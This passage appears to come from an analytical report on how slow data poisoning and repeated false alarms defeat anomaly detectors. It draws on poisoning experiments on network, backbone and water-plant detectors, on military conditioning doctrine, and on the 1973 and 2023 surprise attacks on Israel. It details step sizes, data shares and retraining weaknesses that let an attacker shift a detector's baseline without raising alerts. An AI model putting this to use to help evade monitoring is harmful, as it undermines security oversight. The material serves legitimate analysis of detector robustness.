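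The close agreement is good evidence that the mathematics describes this detector correctly, but weaker evidence about detectors in the field. The test drew its harmless requests at random from a fixed pool of 500, so normal behaviour could not change during the test, even though such change is the reason for updating a baseline. Both attacks also required the baseline to move less than a fifth of a radius, whereas it has to move two radii in the example where activity rises from 100 to 160.

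### The share that a watched group supplies

Applying these results to surveillance is an inference, since Kloft and Laskov tested only web requests. An intruder at a busy server supplies a small share of the data because thousands of ordinary visitors use it too. A person whose baseline is built from their own history supplies nearly all of it, so *v* is close to 100% and the ceiling effectively disappears. The formula for full control then applies, and the distance depends only on time. Even if a tenth of the records belonged to somebody else by mistake, the simple ceiling would be nine radii, and the baseline would be far from its starting point long before it reached that limit.

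The most that one member can shift a group baseline can be very small. If 50 similar truck depots contribute equally to one baseline, a single depot supplies 2% of the data and can move the baseline by about 0.02 radii, however long it takes. With a radius of 20 trucks, that is about 0.4 trucks. One phone among a million has a negligible effect.

The share in the theorem is a share of observations, however, so an assessor has to count the observations the watched group can influence. If a port's baseline uses the daily total of ship movements, a group that owns a tenth of the ships still influences every observation, because its ships are in every total. The harmless ships add to each total but never form separate data points that could pull the average back. A detector that stored each ship's movements separately would come much closer to the model.

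A group baseline protects against a shift only to the extent that its members act independently. That is a reasonable assumption for commuters, but not for units of a single military force. If an analyst compares one air base with 19 others in the same air force, that base supplies only 5% of the data, but the air force's commanders can raise activity at all 20 bases, so their effective share is 100%.

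Detection can also fail when the baseline doesn't move. A group baseline has to cover the differences between its members, so its radius tends to be larger. If the 50 depots need a radius of 60 trucks where one depot alone would need 20, a depot can depart three times as far from its own routine without raising an alert or shifting the baseline. The ceiling on how far the baseline can be moved is measured in radii, so it also triples in trucks. But a tighter radius would flag more people like Xie and colleagues' night-shift worker.

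### Where the assumptions give way

The model assumes that the adversary always knows the detector and its current baseline exactly. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption on the principle that security should never depend on keeping a method secret, and they point out that an intruder who can read a server's traffic can roughly reconstruct what the detector learned. A group under surveillance is in a much worse position, and it is doubtful that it could obtain such knowledge. Wang (2026), in *Securing Machine Learning*, describes a way to reconstruct detectors built from spheres, but it works only for someone who can submit points and see whether the detector classifies each one as normal.

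However, ignorance mostly affects how fast the baseline moves. Observations that reach only half the permitted distance, whether from caution or because the change is innocent, move the baseline half as fast and halve the ceiling. If the group supplies all the data, there is no ceiling. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016) examines adversaries who see neither the training data nor anything about the population it comes from, and gives examples of simple attacks that still harm the learner. Harming a learner in general is easier than steering it towards one chosen behaviour, so the paper only partly supports the idea that secrecy is a weak defence.

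Treating normality as a single round region is another simplification. Kloft and Laskov extend the proofs to other shapes by measuring distance in a transformed space where the region is still a sphere, but they acknowledge that the condition about even scatter can fail there. Many detectors also use several regions. The three that Wang presents have 3, 25 and 350 spheres, and the one with 350 covers 9,266 records of traffic from internet-connected devices, or about 26 records per sphere. Wang does not study what happens when such a detector updates, but if each sphere learned only from the points that fell inside it, a person's influence on a sphere would depend on their share of the data in that sphere. A person who supplies a millionth of a city's data might supply a fifth of the data in a small sphere for people who travel to one industrial estate at 3 a.m., and would then escape much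 of the protection that a group baseline provides against shifting.

Some later theory covers other kinds of learner. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate upper limits on the damage an attack can do to programs that remove outliers before fitting a model, and constructed an attack that comes close to the limit. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, study an adversary for whom each training example has a fixed probability of being open to replacement, and who can only substitute correctly labelled examples. This adversary can still raise the error on a chosen test case. The restriction to correct labels resembles surveillance, where the records of a shifting routine are all true. Neither analysis gives a limit that applies directly to a neural network trained on people's movements.

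The condition that the radius stay fixed matters more for the detectors that services are likely to use. Kloft and Laskov warn that a radius that updates itself would also be open to poisoning, and detectors that scale their limits to recent variation have such a radius. When alternating busy and quiet days at the truck depot widened the detector's limits, the displacement was zero by Kloft and Laskov's measure.

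The ceiling also depends on the harmless data keeping the same average. If ordinary traffic at the other 49 depots is growing, their data pull the baseline up. The ceiling then limits only how far one depot can move the baseline away from the others, not how far they all move together. If a depot prepared an operation during a regional boom, most of the shift in the baseline would come from growth at the other depots.

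Finally, the model leaves out human review, which could break the process at any point. Reviewers usually start from alerts, however, and a group that supplies all of its own baseline data and stays within the radius produces none. When the group supplies only part of the data, the detector begins to flag harmless units whose behavior hasn't changed, because the baseline has moved away from them. These alerts are the best evidence of a shift that this kind of detector can offer, provided an analyst investigates their cause. Enlarging the radius to clear them gives the baseline more room to move.

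## What experiments on slow poisoning found

Kloft and Laskov's detector is simple enough to analyse mathematically. With most others, the only way to learn how far slow poisoning can go is to try it. Researchers have done so on file-sharing networks, an internet backbone and industrial plants, with widely differing results. In a network whose computers learned from one another, attackers making up 5% of the members caused large errors within a day. Neural detectors in a water-treatment plant resisted poisoning at first, but two years later a team that included the same researchers got past them.

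### The original frog-boiling attack

A file-sharing program works faster if it downloads from computers that respond quickly, but measuring the delay between every pair of computers would take too long. A network coordinate system gives each computer a position on an imaginary map, so that the distance between two computers' positions predicts the delay between those computers. Each computer regularly contacts a few others, gets their positions, times the replies, and moves its own position slightly to fit the measured delays.

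Members that report false positions can ruin the map. In 2007 Zage and Nita-Rotaru proposed a filter that compares each report with those already accepted and discards it if it lies too far from them or changes too fast. The filter also leaves discarded reports out of the history it uses for later comparisons. The invented detector took the same precaution, which failed to stop a slow rise.

Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2009), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, got past this filter with attackers that shifted their reported positions a little at each contact. The name comes from the popular story that a frog will jump out of hot water but stay in water that heats slowly. They ran the attack on PlanetLab, a research network of about 400 computers, and measured the typical gap between predicted and actual delay as a share of the actual delay. Without attackers, this error was about 0.11. When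 attackers controlled 5% of the computers, the reported error was 0.28 after two hours and 0.57 after 14.

For comparison, the researchers removed the filter and had 11% of the computers report random positions. The error stayed between 0.20 and 0.23, so the slow attack did more damage with the filter in place than random reports did without it.

The two-hour figure is doubtful because elsewhere in the paper, an attack with the standard step size took about four hours to have any effect, even with 11% attackers, and the error was only 0.25 at 500 minutes. The 14-hour figure fits the other results better, since the error at 1,000 minutes was also above 0.5. Larger steps, of 5 or 10 milliseconds instead of 1 or 2, took effect in about half the time and still evaded detection.

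Kloft and Laskov's ceiling, which would let a 5% share of the data move a baseline by only about 0.05 radii, does not apply to these results. The ceiling assumes that harmless data keep the same average, which they do not in a coordinate network. A computer that accepts a false position shifts its own and reports the shifted position to others, so the harmless data shift too. The filter's limits also come from recent reports, so they can shift with the attack. A movement detector that compares people partly with their companions could have a similar weakness if the companions' habits also shifted.

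Honest computers still affected each other's positions somewhat. In another version, the attacker used 6% of the computers to try to split the network into two groups and move them to opposite ends of the map. The groups separated but never reached the chosen positions, because each kept pulling the other back.

In an extended version of the paper, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues (2011) tried the attack on two stronger defences. One predicts how each computer's position will change, using settings supplied by trusted computers that communicate only with one another. The other, Veracity, has several witnesses check a reported position and accepts it if most find only a small error. The attack split the network under both defences. Against the first, it barely raised the median error, so an operator who relied on that figure alone would have seen little wrong.

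These attackers wanted to spoil a map and had no later event to hide. Unlike a truck on a road, they could also report any position they liked. The attack was still distinctive enough that Seibert, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues, in *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks*, set out to train classifiers to detect it.

### One week of poisoning or three

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to the surveillance problem because its intruder prepares the detector for a particular event. The study used internet traffic records from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. The records give the traffic on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 measurements per link each week. The intruder controls one hub and plans to flood a route with traffic. In the week before the flood, while the detector is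 collecting its training data, the intruder adds junk traffic to the same route.

The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns of measurements rising and falling together that account for most of the variation in the data. It treats those patterns as normal and raises an alert when the traffic deviates too far from them.

Junk traffic that swings up and down can make activity on the target route one of these main patterns. The truck depot's limits widened for a similar reason when busy and quiet days began to alternate. The more effective of the two methods tested added the most junk when traffic at the hub was already high, so the swings grew while the average rose only a little.

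| Poisoning | Added traffic on the route | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4% |
| One week | 4% on average | about 8% |
| One week | 10% on average | 24% |
| Three weeks | Volume grows by 5% a week | 50% |

In the last two rows, the slow attack ended with more added traffic than the fast one, because growth of 5% a week compounds to almost 16% after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a 2009 paper by the same group, compares the two approaches more directly. It reports that the slow version needs much less junk traffic and takes only moderately longer.

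In *Antidote* (2009), the same group (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues) found that three poisoning schemes substantially raised an intruder's chance of evading this kind of detector. They also proposed a more robust detector.

The detector used data from the whole network, and the intruder controlled only one hub. In Kloft and Laskov's model, a detector is well protected when an attacker controls such a small share of its data. Principal component analysis offers less protection because it picks out variation, and one erratic route can contribute more variation than many steady ones. Anyone assessing a group baseline therefore needs to know how the program combines the members' data as well as how many members there are. One depot in 50 supplies only 2% of an average but could supply much more of the variation.

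The two-page 2008 paper does not report how often the junk traffic itself set off alerts. It reports that letting the detector keep more patterns, an obvious adjustment, gave no useful protection.

### Why the water plant was harder to fool

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested neural networks that operators retrain regularly to keep up with concept drift. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild normal data well, so a large error suggests an anomaly.

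The data came from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. The plant's 51 sensor readings and machine states were recorded every second over seven days of normal running and four days with staged attacks. In a typical attack, a false sensor reading shows a low water level in a full tank, so the controller keeps the water flowing until the tank overflows. Kravchik and Shabtai asked whether an attacker could first feed the detector a series of milder false readings, none of which raised an alert, until it no longer flagged the full attack. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained.

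Two algorithms searched for such a series for each of ten attacks and found none for any attack at its original size. After the researchers scaled the attacks down, the detector missed four. One of these was too small to raise an alert even without poisoning. When the researchers added two related sensors to the detector, the algorithms could no longer hide the other three, and halving the alert threshold let the detector catch the one that needed no poisoning.

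Part of the explanation is physical. When water flows into a tank, the level has to rise, so a detector that monitors both flow and level can identify a false reading in either. Extra sensors give it more relationships to check. The attackers controlled only one sensor and could not adjust the others to match.

Each false value also had to look plausible beside the values before and after it, because the detector examined short, overlapping stretches of data and each value appeared in several of them. On artificial wave signals, the algorithms could hide moderate changes within the normal range, but not significant changes that pushed the wave above its usual peak. Most of the plant attacks were of the second kind. In one, the false water level exceeded the highest level in the training data by 81% of the sensor's normal range.

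Retraining also limited the attacks. The detector was retrained on old data along with the new, and the amount of false data needed grew roughly in proportion to the amount of old data, much as Kloft and Laskov's formula for a fixed memory predicts. To hide the largest change they could in the simplest wave tests, the algorithms needed more false data than the detector had genuine data. The detector also had to keep recognising normal data after training on the false readings, or it would start raising false alarms. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that their network may have been too small to learn the false pattern without forgetting part of the real one.

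The researchers concluded that detectors of this kind cannot easily be manipulated. But their evidence was only that two algorithms failed to find a successful poisoning, which does not prove that none exists.

### How the later study got through

The same two researchers and two colleagues largely reversed that result in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022). They tested seven attacks on the water plant against four versions of the detector, which looked at 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time. The simpler algorithm, which moves step by step from normal readings towards the attack, succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations. The attacker still controlled one sensor, and the detector watched three or four related signals, a precaution that had been enough in 2020. The algorithms also hid attacks in data from two other water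 systems.

The paper does not explain the reversal, but the tests differed in ways that probably matter. The 2020 study used recorded attacks, some with values far outside the normal range. The 2022 study left out the three most extreme attacks and recreated the others by altering clean data, changing values by no more than the sensor's full normal range. The 2022 results therefore refute the general claim that these detectors resist poisoning, but they are weaker evidence about extreme values.

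The number of rounds of false data needed depended heavily on the detector's settings. To hide an attack in which a sensor reports too high a water level, the simpler algorithm needed one round when the detector processed two readings at a time and 15 when it processed 30. Lower thresholds also increased the number of rounds and made some attacks impossible to hide. On artificial signals, a detector that processed two readings at a time took 8 rounds to poison, and one that processed 22 took 5. When both monitored the same signal and either could raise an alert, the attacker needed 62 rounds.

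However, Kravchik and colleagues found that on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could get the detector to accept almost anything the network could output. They considered such an attack impractical because normal drift would spoil the poisoning and a human operator would be more likely to notice. They stopped each search after 300 attempts.

Most of these tests assumed that the attacker knew the detector exactly. When Kravchik and colleagues prepared false data for an autoencoder and then used them on a different type of neural network, all 70 attempts failed. The false data lowered the second network's error on the attack about as much as the first's, but not enough to prevent an alert. In a milder test, the researchers kept the autoencoder and changed only its training method. Of 32 successful poisonings, 13 still worked with one alternative method and 9 with another.

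In a running plant, controllers respond to a false reading by opening or closing valves, which changes other readings and may trigger an alert or shut the plant down too soon. Recorded data lacks this feedback, so Kravchik and colleagues used a standard simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, and designed four attacks that would force a shutdown.

The researchers hid all four attacks after 4 to 11 rounds of false readings. In one case the detector still raised 71 alerts, down from 349, but these came just before the plant shut down, too late to help. The researchers had to build two extra models for each attack, one to predict how the plant would respond and one to predict when it would shut down. For one attack, the second model drew on 19,537 simulated cases. The more sophisticated search algorithm was too erratic to use in the simulator.

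The two studies together suggest that slow poisoning is harder in a complex system mainly because its effects are hard to predict. An attacker with an accurate copy of the plant and the detector can overcome much of that difficulty by trial and error.

### Drift that detectors fail to see

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, March 2026) examined how fast a robot's sensor readings must drift before software detects the drift, with no attacker and no retraining. The study used four simulated robots, each with a neural network that predicted its next set of readings. From step 300 of a 1,000-step run, Hong added a growing error to the speed readings and checked whether the network's predictions became unusually bad.

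Hong compared three families of detector. The first tracked a running average of the prediction error, the second tracked how much the error varied, and the third looked for individual errors near the top of their earlier range. All three almost never detected drift below a threshold rate and almost always detected it slightly above that rate. The threshold for the first family depended on how strictly Hong set the detector, and the table gives its range.

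| Simulated robot | Drift per step at the threshold | Total drift after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged) | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.2–2.8 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.2–2.1 |
| Hopper (one-legged) | 0.007–0.012 | the robot usually falls first |

The last column shows why these thresholds are not fixed limits. The detectors compared each run with its first 300 steps and never updated that baseline, so a steady drift would probably have been detected eventually. If the invented detector's baseline is fixed at 100, a rise of 0.1 a day raises an alert only on day 201. Someone who stopped watching after 60 days would conclude that the rise was undetectable.

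For each robot, a simple formula related the threshold to the detector's settings fairly well, but a formula fitted to all four robots at once worked poorly. Hopper had the most accurate network but needed the fastest drift to raise an alert, so prediction accuracy was no guide to the threshold either. A service that measured how much drift its detector misses in one city or military unit could not safely assume the same figure elsewhere.

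Hong also tested a drift that swung back and forth once every 100 steps, and reports that no detector caught it at any strength. Hong's explanation is that positive and negative deviations cancel out. This is doubtful because the software squares each error, so opposite errors add up. The size of the drift explains part of the result. At a setting of 0.01, the steady drift grows to 7 by the end of the run, while the swing never exceeds 0.01. But size doesn't explain everything, because the most sensitive detectors caught steady drifts in HalfCheetah that stayed below about 0.2, yet missed swings of 0.5.

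Hong's Walker2d results also cast doubt on the claim that the detectors miss swings in the readings. Hong reports false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift, so it is hard to see how the same detectors could have raised close to zero alerts when the readings were swinging. The claim needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

In Hopper, the robot sometimes fell before the detector could catch the drift. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after an average of 25 steps, whereas the detector needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is unstable to begin with, and the robot fell in about half of runs with hardly any drift. But the same problem arises whenever an operation can finish before the detector has enough data, for example when the detector needs a month of evidence and the operation takes two weeks.

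### When more poison backfires

Yang, Lie and Papernot (August 2026) studied attacks on a system of two programs in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. A classifier labels software as harmless or malicious, and a drift detector picks out the samples that differ most from the training data. Human analysts examine those samples, and the defender adds them to the training set. The system therefore learns from flagged data instead of leaving it out of the update.

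The attacker in the study knew a tenth of the original training data and added a hidden pattern to harmless programs. The defender's analysts would correctly label these programs harmless, and the retrained classifier would associate the pattern with harmless software. Malware carrying the pattern then had to get past the classifier and stay out of the 500 most unusual samples, which the analysts would check. The defender chose those 500 from about 6,200 samples of Windows software or 4,100 Android apps.

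With 100 poisoned Windows samples, the classifier alone let through between 87% and 100% of the malware, depending on which model the attacker had used to design the pattern. When Yang and colleagues counted only malware that also avoided the analysts' check, adding more poisoned samples sometimes lowered the attack's success rate.

The cause was the autoencoder inside the drift detector. It must rebuild every training sample, so it has to keep different samples apart in its compressed map of the data. As poisoned samples accumulated, the space near the centre of the harmless programs became crowded, and the network moved samples with the hidden pattern further out, where they looked unusual. In one small network, the disguised malware's average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned Windows samples increased from 100 to 1,000. In a larger network with more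 space, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59.

Bigger changes to the malware could also backfire, even without poisoning. They made the classifier more confident that a program was harmless, but also gave the program a combination of features unlike any in the training data.

In Kloft and Laskov's model, every accepted hostile point pushes the baseline further in the attacker's chosen direction. Yang and colleagues' malware experiments show that a neural detector can respond in the opposite way, but they retrained the models only once, so their results don't show how it would respond to a slow attack. They also assumed that the attacker supplied every sample added in that round, which would be unusual in practice.

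### Where surveillance data differ

None of these experiments tested anomaly detection on human movement, ship tracks or communications metadata, so applying their results to pattern-of-life monitoring relies on an imperfect analogy.

The experiments had far more data than a truck depot or a commuter provides. The water plant recorded each sensor about 600,000 times in a normal week, and the internet backbone measured each link 2,016 times. The depot's whole baseline is 30 numbers, and a person may make only a few stops a day. The amount of poison needed tends to grow with the amount of stored data, so a small baseline takes fewer observations to move. But those observations also arrive more slowly, so the 14 hours or three weeks in the experiments cannot be converted into a figure for a depot or a commuter.

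Human behaviour is also noisier than a machine's. Kravchik and colleagues found that the water plant's alert threshold could be cut from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, so the defender could easily make poisoning harder. The depot's daily traffic typically varies by 20% of its average, and a service already swamped by false alerts can't tighten its threshold nearly as much.

The physical relationships that protected the water plant would offer less protection here. They worked because the false readings contradicted the true ones. If a depot really sends out more trucks, satellite images, phone locations and road traffic will all show the increase. Extra sources would help only if they covered something that did not change along with the trucks, such as the order book.

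The service probably benefits from the fact that a watched group gets less feedback than the attackers in these experiments did. The search algorithms in the plant studies could retrain a copy of the detector after every step and check whether it raised an alert. The coordinate attackers could ask targets for their current positions. A watched group normally sees neither the baseline nor the alerts, and the 70 failures against an unfamiliar network suggest that this matters a great deal. But those attempts aimed at one precisely defined attack, whereas a general rise in activity can shift an own-history baseline even if no specific attack is planned.

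The experimenters also had labels showing which data were hostile and when each attack took place, so they could count the attacks the detector missed. An intelligence service usually can't do this, and its alert log might look much the same even if its detector went from missing 4% of operations to missing 50%, as the one on the backbone did. Simulated populations such as NUMOSIM have the necessary labels, so researchers could measure the effect for people's movements by letting a detector retrain on the four weeks that they now use only for testing.

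## How repeated false alarms make a warning sign look routine

A slow shift escapes notice because no single step sets off an alert. A group can also come to look harmless if it sets off an alert every time and nothing follows. Analysts close the first few alerts as false positives, and by the tenth they expect the same outcome before they look. They then give the alert less weight, as does any software trained on their verdicts, even if the baseline has not moved.

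### What a closed alert does to the next one

Suppose the invented truck depot belongs to an army and sends 40 trucks to a training area once a month. A convoy day scores 5 against the usual 20 trucks a day and raises an alert. The operators leave flagged days out of the 30-day window, so the convoys never enter the baseline and the twentieth convoy still scores 5. After each convoy, an analyst watches the depot for two weeks, sees the trucks return and nothing else happen, and closes the alert as harmless.

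The analyst can use this record to estimate the chance that the next convoy is the start of an operation:

chance = (1 + convoys that began an operation) / (10 + convoys seen)

The 1 and the 10 represent the analyst's belief, before the first convoy, that about one in ten convoys would be serious. This is a standard Bayesian estimate, in which experience gradually outweighs the starting belief.

| Harmless convoys so far | Estimated chance that the next one is serious |
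|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 6.7% |
| 15 | 4% |
| 30 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 2% |

Lowering the estimate after thirty false alarms is reasonable, since most alerts are false and those thirty are evidence. But a low estimate doesn't by itself justify doing nothing. If a missed attack would do 50 times as much harm as a precautionary response, and the response would prevent all of that harm, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 2%. On these figures, the service should still respond to the fortieth convoy.

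The formula assumes that every convoy has the same chance of preceding an attack. If the army's commanders have planned twenty rehearsals followed by an attack, the estimate just before the attack is 1 in 30, but the real chance is 100%. All twenty earlier verdicts were correct, but they recorded the results of earlier decisions, and the attack depends on a new one.

Some verdicts may also be wrong in a way nobody can check. When a service responds visibly to an alert, for example by moving troops, the other side may call off a real attack, which makes the response look unnecessary. Suppose the service responds to ten convoys and nothing follows, but two of them would have become attacks if it had stayed put. The service would record no attacks in ten and estimate the chance of one at 5%. Counting the two cancelled attacks would raise the estimate to 15%.

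### Where the verdicts enter a retrained model

Repeated false alarms make a warning sign look routine most directly through the labels analysts give them. A service with more alerts than its analysts can read may rank them with a second program, trained on how analysts closed earlier alerts. In the malware study by Yang and colleagues, analysts' verdicts also went back into the training data, but those analysts could examine the flagged program itself. A "harmless" label on a convoy means only that no attack followed within two weeks, so a driving course and a rehearsal for an invasion get the same label.

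If the ranking program uses the formula above and analysts read only alerts rated 4% or higher, they will read the first sixteen convoy alerts but not the seventeenth. The rating is then unlikely to recover. If the software automatically closes unread alerts as harmless, the rating falls further even though nobody has checked those alerts. If the software leaves unread alerts out of the count, the rating stays at 3.8% because there are no new verdicts to raise it.

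A neural network trained on the same labels may also apply them to other depots that look similar. That saves time when all the depots are harmless. But a depot sending out its first convoy would then get a low rating because of what other units had done, even though its commander may have different plans.

Operators can also raise the threshold. Raising it from 3 to 5.5 moves the upper limit from 32 trucks to 42, so the monthly convoys no longer trigger alarms. An increase to 40 trucks for any other reason does not trigger one either. If 50 depots share the threshold, the change also applies to the 49 that never held an exercise.

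A rule that suppresses one type of alert hides less unrelated activity. For example, "No alerts for convoys to the training area" leaves other increases at the depot visible. But unless the rule has a size limit, it hides a convoy of 140 trucks as well as one of 40. Analysts who join later also may not know that the rule exists. It is not publicly known how often intelligence services do any of these things.

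### Conditioning in military doctrine

Conditioning is the deliberate use of this effect. The US joint manual *Military Deception* (2012) lists it among the functions of deception. A force accustoms an adversary to certain patterns of behaviour, creating impressions it can exploit at a time of its choosing. The US Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) includes two forms of conditioning in a table of sample techniques. One is making the enemy less sensitive to a pattern. The other is repeating a routine until the enemy expects it to continue, while preparing something different.

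The US Army also uses the word for people's failure to notice small changes that add up to a large one, with the Channel Dash as its example. This is much closer to gradual baseline shifting, which, unlike repetition, does not fill the log with closed alerts. The manual uses a different term, "cry-wolf syndrome", for repeated false alarms, with Egypt in 1973 as its example.

Manuals of this kind are good evidence that armed forces try to condition their opponents, but not of how often it works, since their historical examples are mostly successes. The US Army's manual also advises that reinforcing a belief the target already holds is generally easier than changing it. This makes the effect of repetition hard to isolate in any real case, because people who dismissed a repeated warning often had other reasons to expect nothing to happen.

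### Egypt's exercises and the alert of May 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and Syrian forces attacked Israel on the Golan Heights. Most of Israel's army consisted of reservists, who needed time to mobilise. Chorev (1996), an Israeli colonel, explains in *Surprise Attack* that the army could not keep its units fully ready for long. In a serious alarm, Israel's leaders therefore had to choose between an expensive call-up and the risk of going without one.

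From 1968 the Egyptian army held large exercises every spring and autumn under the name Tahrir, or Liberation. Israel also received reports of a coming war in December 1972 and again in April and May 1973, as Egypt massed troops, artillery and bridging equipment on its side of the canal. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war very unlikely, but Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, prepared for it. In an alert code-named Blue-White, the Israeli army called up some reservists, set up a new armoured division and moved emergency stores closer to the front.

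No attack came. The call-up had cost the treasury a great deal, and Zeira's standing rose because he had been right. It is still unclear whether Egypt meant to attack in May, so the alarm may not have been false.

The autumn exercise, Tahrir 41, was due to run from 1 to 7 October. Israeli officers knew its scenario, in which the Egyptian army crossed the canal and took the whole of Sinai within a week. This was so far beyond Egypt's abilities that it made the preparations look more like an exercise. Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and announced on 4 October that it was sending some of them home. Most Egyptian officers also believed they were taking part in an exercise. Battalion commanders learned of the war on 5 October and platoon commanders only six hours before it began, so much of the routine behaviour that Israeli observers saw was genuine.

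Israeli intelligence noticed that the Egyptians were using their radios unusually heavily for a peacetime exercise and had an exceptional number of troops near the canal, but still judged the activity to be an exercise. Analysts could explain almost any amount of activity that way, much as a suppression rule without a size limit can hide an anomaly however large it is.

Even watching Egyptian troops openly practise for the actual river crossing reassured the Israelis. Avraham Adan, who commanded an Israeli armoured division in the war, recalled thinking that the Egyptians' training in front of the Israelis "shows that they have no serious intentions" (quoted in Edmondson, 2020, *Deception Through Perception*).

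The US Army counts 23 earlier Egyptian call-ups of reservists, but this figure is unverified. Two exercises a year from 1968 would come to about a dozen, so a total of 23 would have to include many other call-ups.

The same passage in the manual contains another doubtful claim, that a source gave Israel so many wrong dates for the war that nobody believed him when he gave the right one. If this is the source whose warning reached Israel's leaders at about 4:30 a.m. on 6 October, they did believe him. By 9:20 Prime Minister Golda Meir had backed Elazar's request to mobilise at least 100,000 troops. The source was right about the day, but he expected the attack at 6 p.m. and it began at about 2 p.m.

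### Repetition or a fixed belief

The usual explanation of the surprise is a belief that Israelis later called "the concept". Edmondson describes it as the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch a large attack without Egypt. Intelligence officers did not expect Egypt to have that ability for years. The Brookings commentary *The fog of certainty* attributes the failure largely to this belief, but also credits Egypt and Syria with a successful deception. Chorev argues that no single cause explains the surprise.

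The false alarm in May may explain why Elazar and other senior commanders behaved differently in October, and this change is the best evidence that the alarm made a difference. In May, Elazar obtained a partial call-up despite Zeira's assurances. In October, he did not press for a general one until the morning of the attack, and senior commanders questioned military intelligence less closely because it had been right the last time. The alarm cannot explain Zeira's own estimate, because he had already thought war very unlikely before it.

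Other things could have held Elazar back. He expected at least 48 hours' warning because Zeira had assured the general staff that he could provide it. Chorev calls reliance on that promise a fatal error, and the official inquiry found no basis for such a guarantee. But Edmondson dates one of Zeira's assurances to 18 April, before the May call-up, so the promise does not easily explain the change. The calendar might explain it, since an election was approaching and the crisis came to a head on the eve of Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, when a call-up was harder to order.

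The Syrian front offers a rough comparison, because no familiar exercise explained the build-up there. Israeli intelligence still read it as defensive, or at most as preparation for a limited attack, which suggests that the concept could lead analysts to dismiss warning signs even without repetition. Elazar, however, took the Syrian build-up more seriously. He moved a tank battalion from Sinai to the Golan on 26 September and the rest of its brigade on 5 October.

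That would fit the idea that Egypt's exercises had made activity on the canal less alarming. But Syrian troops were also much closer to Israeli positions, with no canal in between, and Israel expected retaliation for shooting down twelve Syrian aircraft on 13 September.

Foreign intelligence services provide another test, since they had not paid for the call-up in May. Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, finds that British and American analysts understood the aims of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, very well, but did not expect the attack because they underestimated what his army could do. This favours a mistaken belief over weariness with false alarms as the explanation for the failure. The evidence is not fully independent, however, because Israeli confidence had influenced British and American officials. Rezk quotes Ray Cline, who ran the US State Department's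 intelligence bureau, as saying that the Israelis had brainwashed the Americans after brainwashing themselves.

Despite the repeated exercises, by 5 October five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in Israeli military intelligence thought war certain or highly likely. The political and military leaders did not know this because they received a single official estimate, which still gave war a low probability. Part of the failure therefore lay in how the service passed on its analysts' views, which neither repetition nor the concept fully explains.

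Israel partly heeded the signs. On 5 October, Elazar went against the official estimate by putting the regular army on high alert and reinforcing the front lines (Even, 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*). These measures fell far short of what the attack required.

The fixed belief probably explains more of the surprise than repetition does, but their effects are hard to separate because each alert that ended quietly also matched what the concept predicted. The case involved no software, so it isn't evidence of how a retrained model would behave, but it does suggest how a model's labels could go wrong. An intelligence service whose leading theory predicted that every alert would be harmless would have closed each one as harmless, and until 6 October events would have matched that label.

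### The SIM cards before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing nearly 1,200 people and taking 251 hostage. In March 2025 the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published a summary of its inquiry into the failure to prevent the attack. According to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), Hamas gradually activated 45 SIM cards between the evening of 5 October and about two hours before the attack. Agents dismissed this because a similar number had been activated in the same period a year earlier.

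The SIM cards belonged to Israeli phone networks, and most were linked to the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force. *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with current and former officers, reports that Israeli intelligence regarded their activation as an early sign of a limited raid, and that nobody there had imagined a raid by thousands of fighters.

According to JNS's *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct. 7*, Shin Bet's southern region sent a message that night telling intelligence and political officials that the activity was "not unusual", since Hamas had carried out similar tests the year before. The message confirms the reasoning and is stronger evidence than the later summary, because Shin Bet wrote it without knowing what was about to happen.

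The precedent did not settle the matter for the whole night. At 1:00 a.m. the Shin Bet reported worrying signs alongside signs of routine and restraint, and judged that Hamas did not want an escalation. In JNS's English version of this message, Hamas was preparing for an attack, while Michigan Public's version refers to emergency preparedness, which could equally have been defensive.

At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet warned the army, the police and the National Security Council that Hamas was activating its communication network in several brigades. The agency lacked details, but said that the accumulated unusual activity, together with other signs, might point to an offensive. At 4:30 the head of the agency met his deputies, and a small team went south to deal with a possible local raid or kidnapping. The attack that began at 6:30 was far larger than the one officials had prepared for.

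### How many cards, and how unusual

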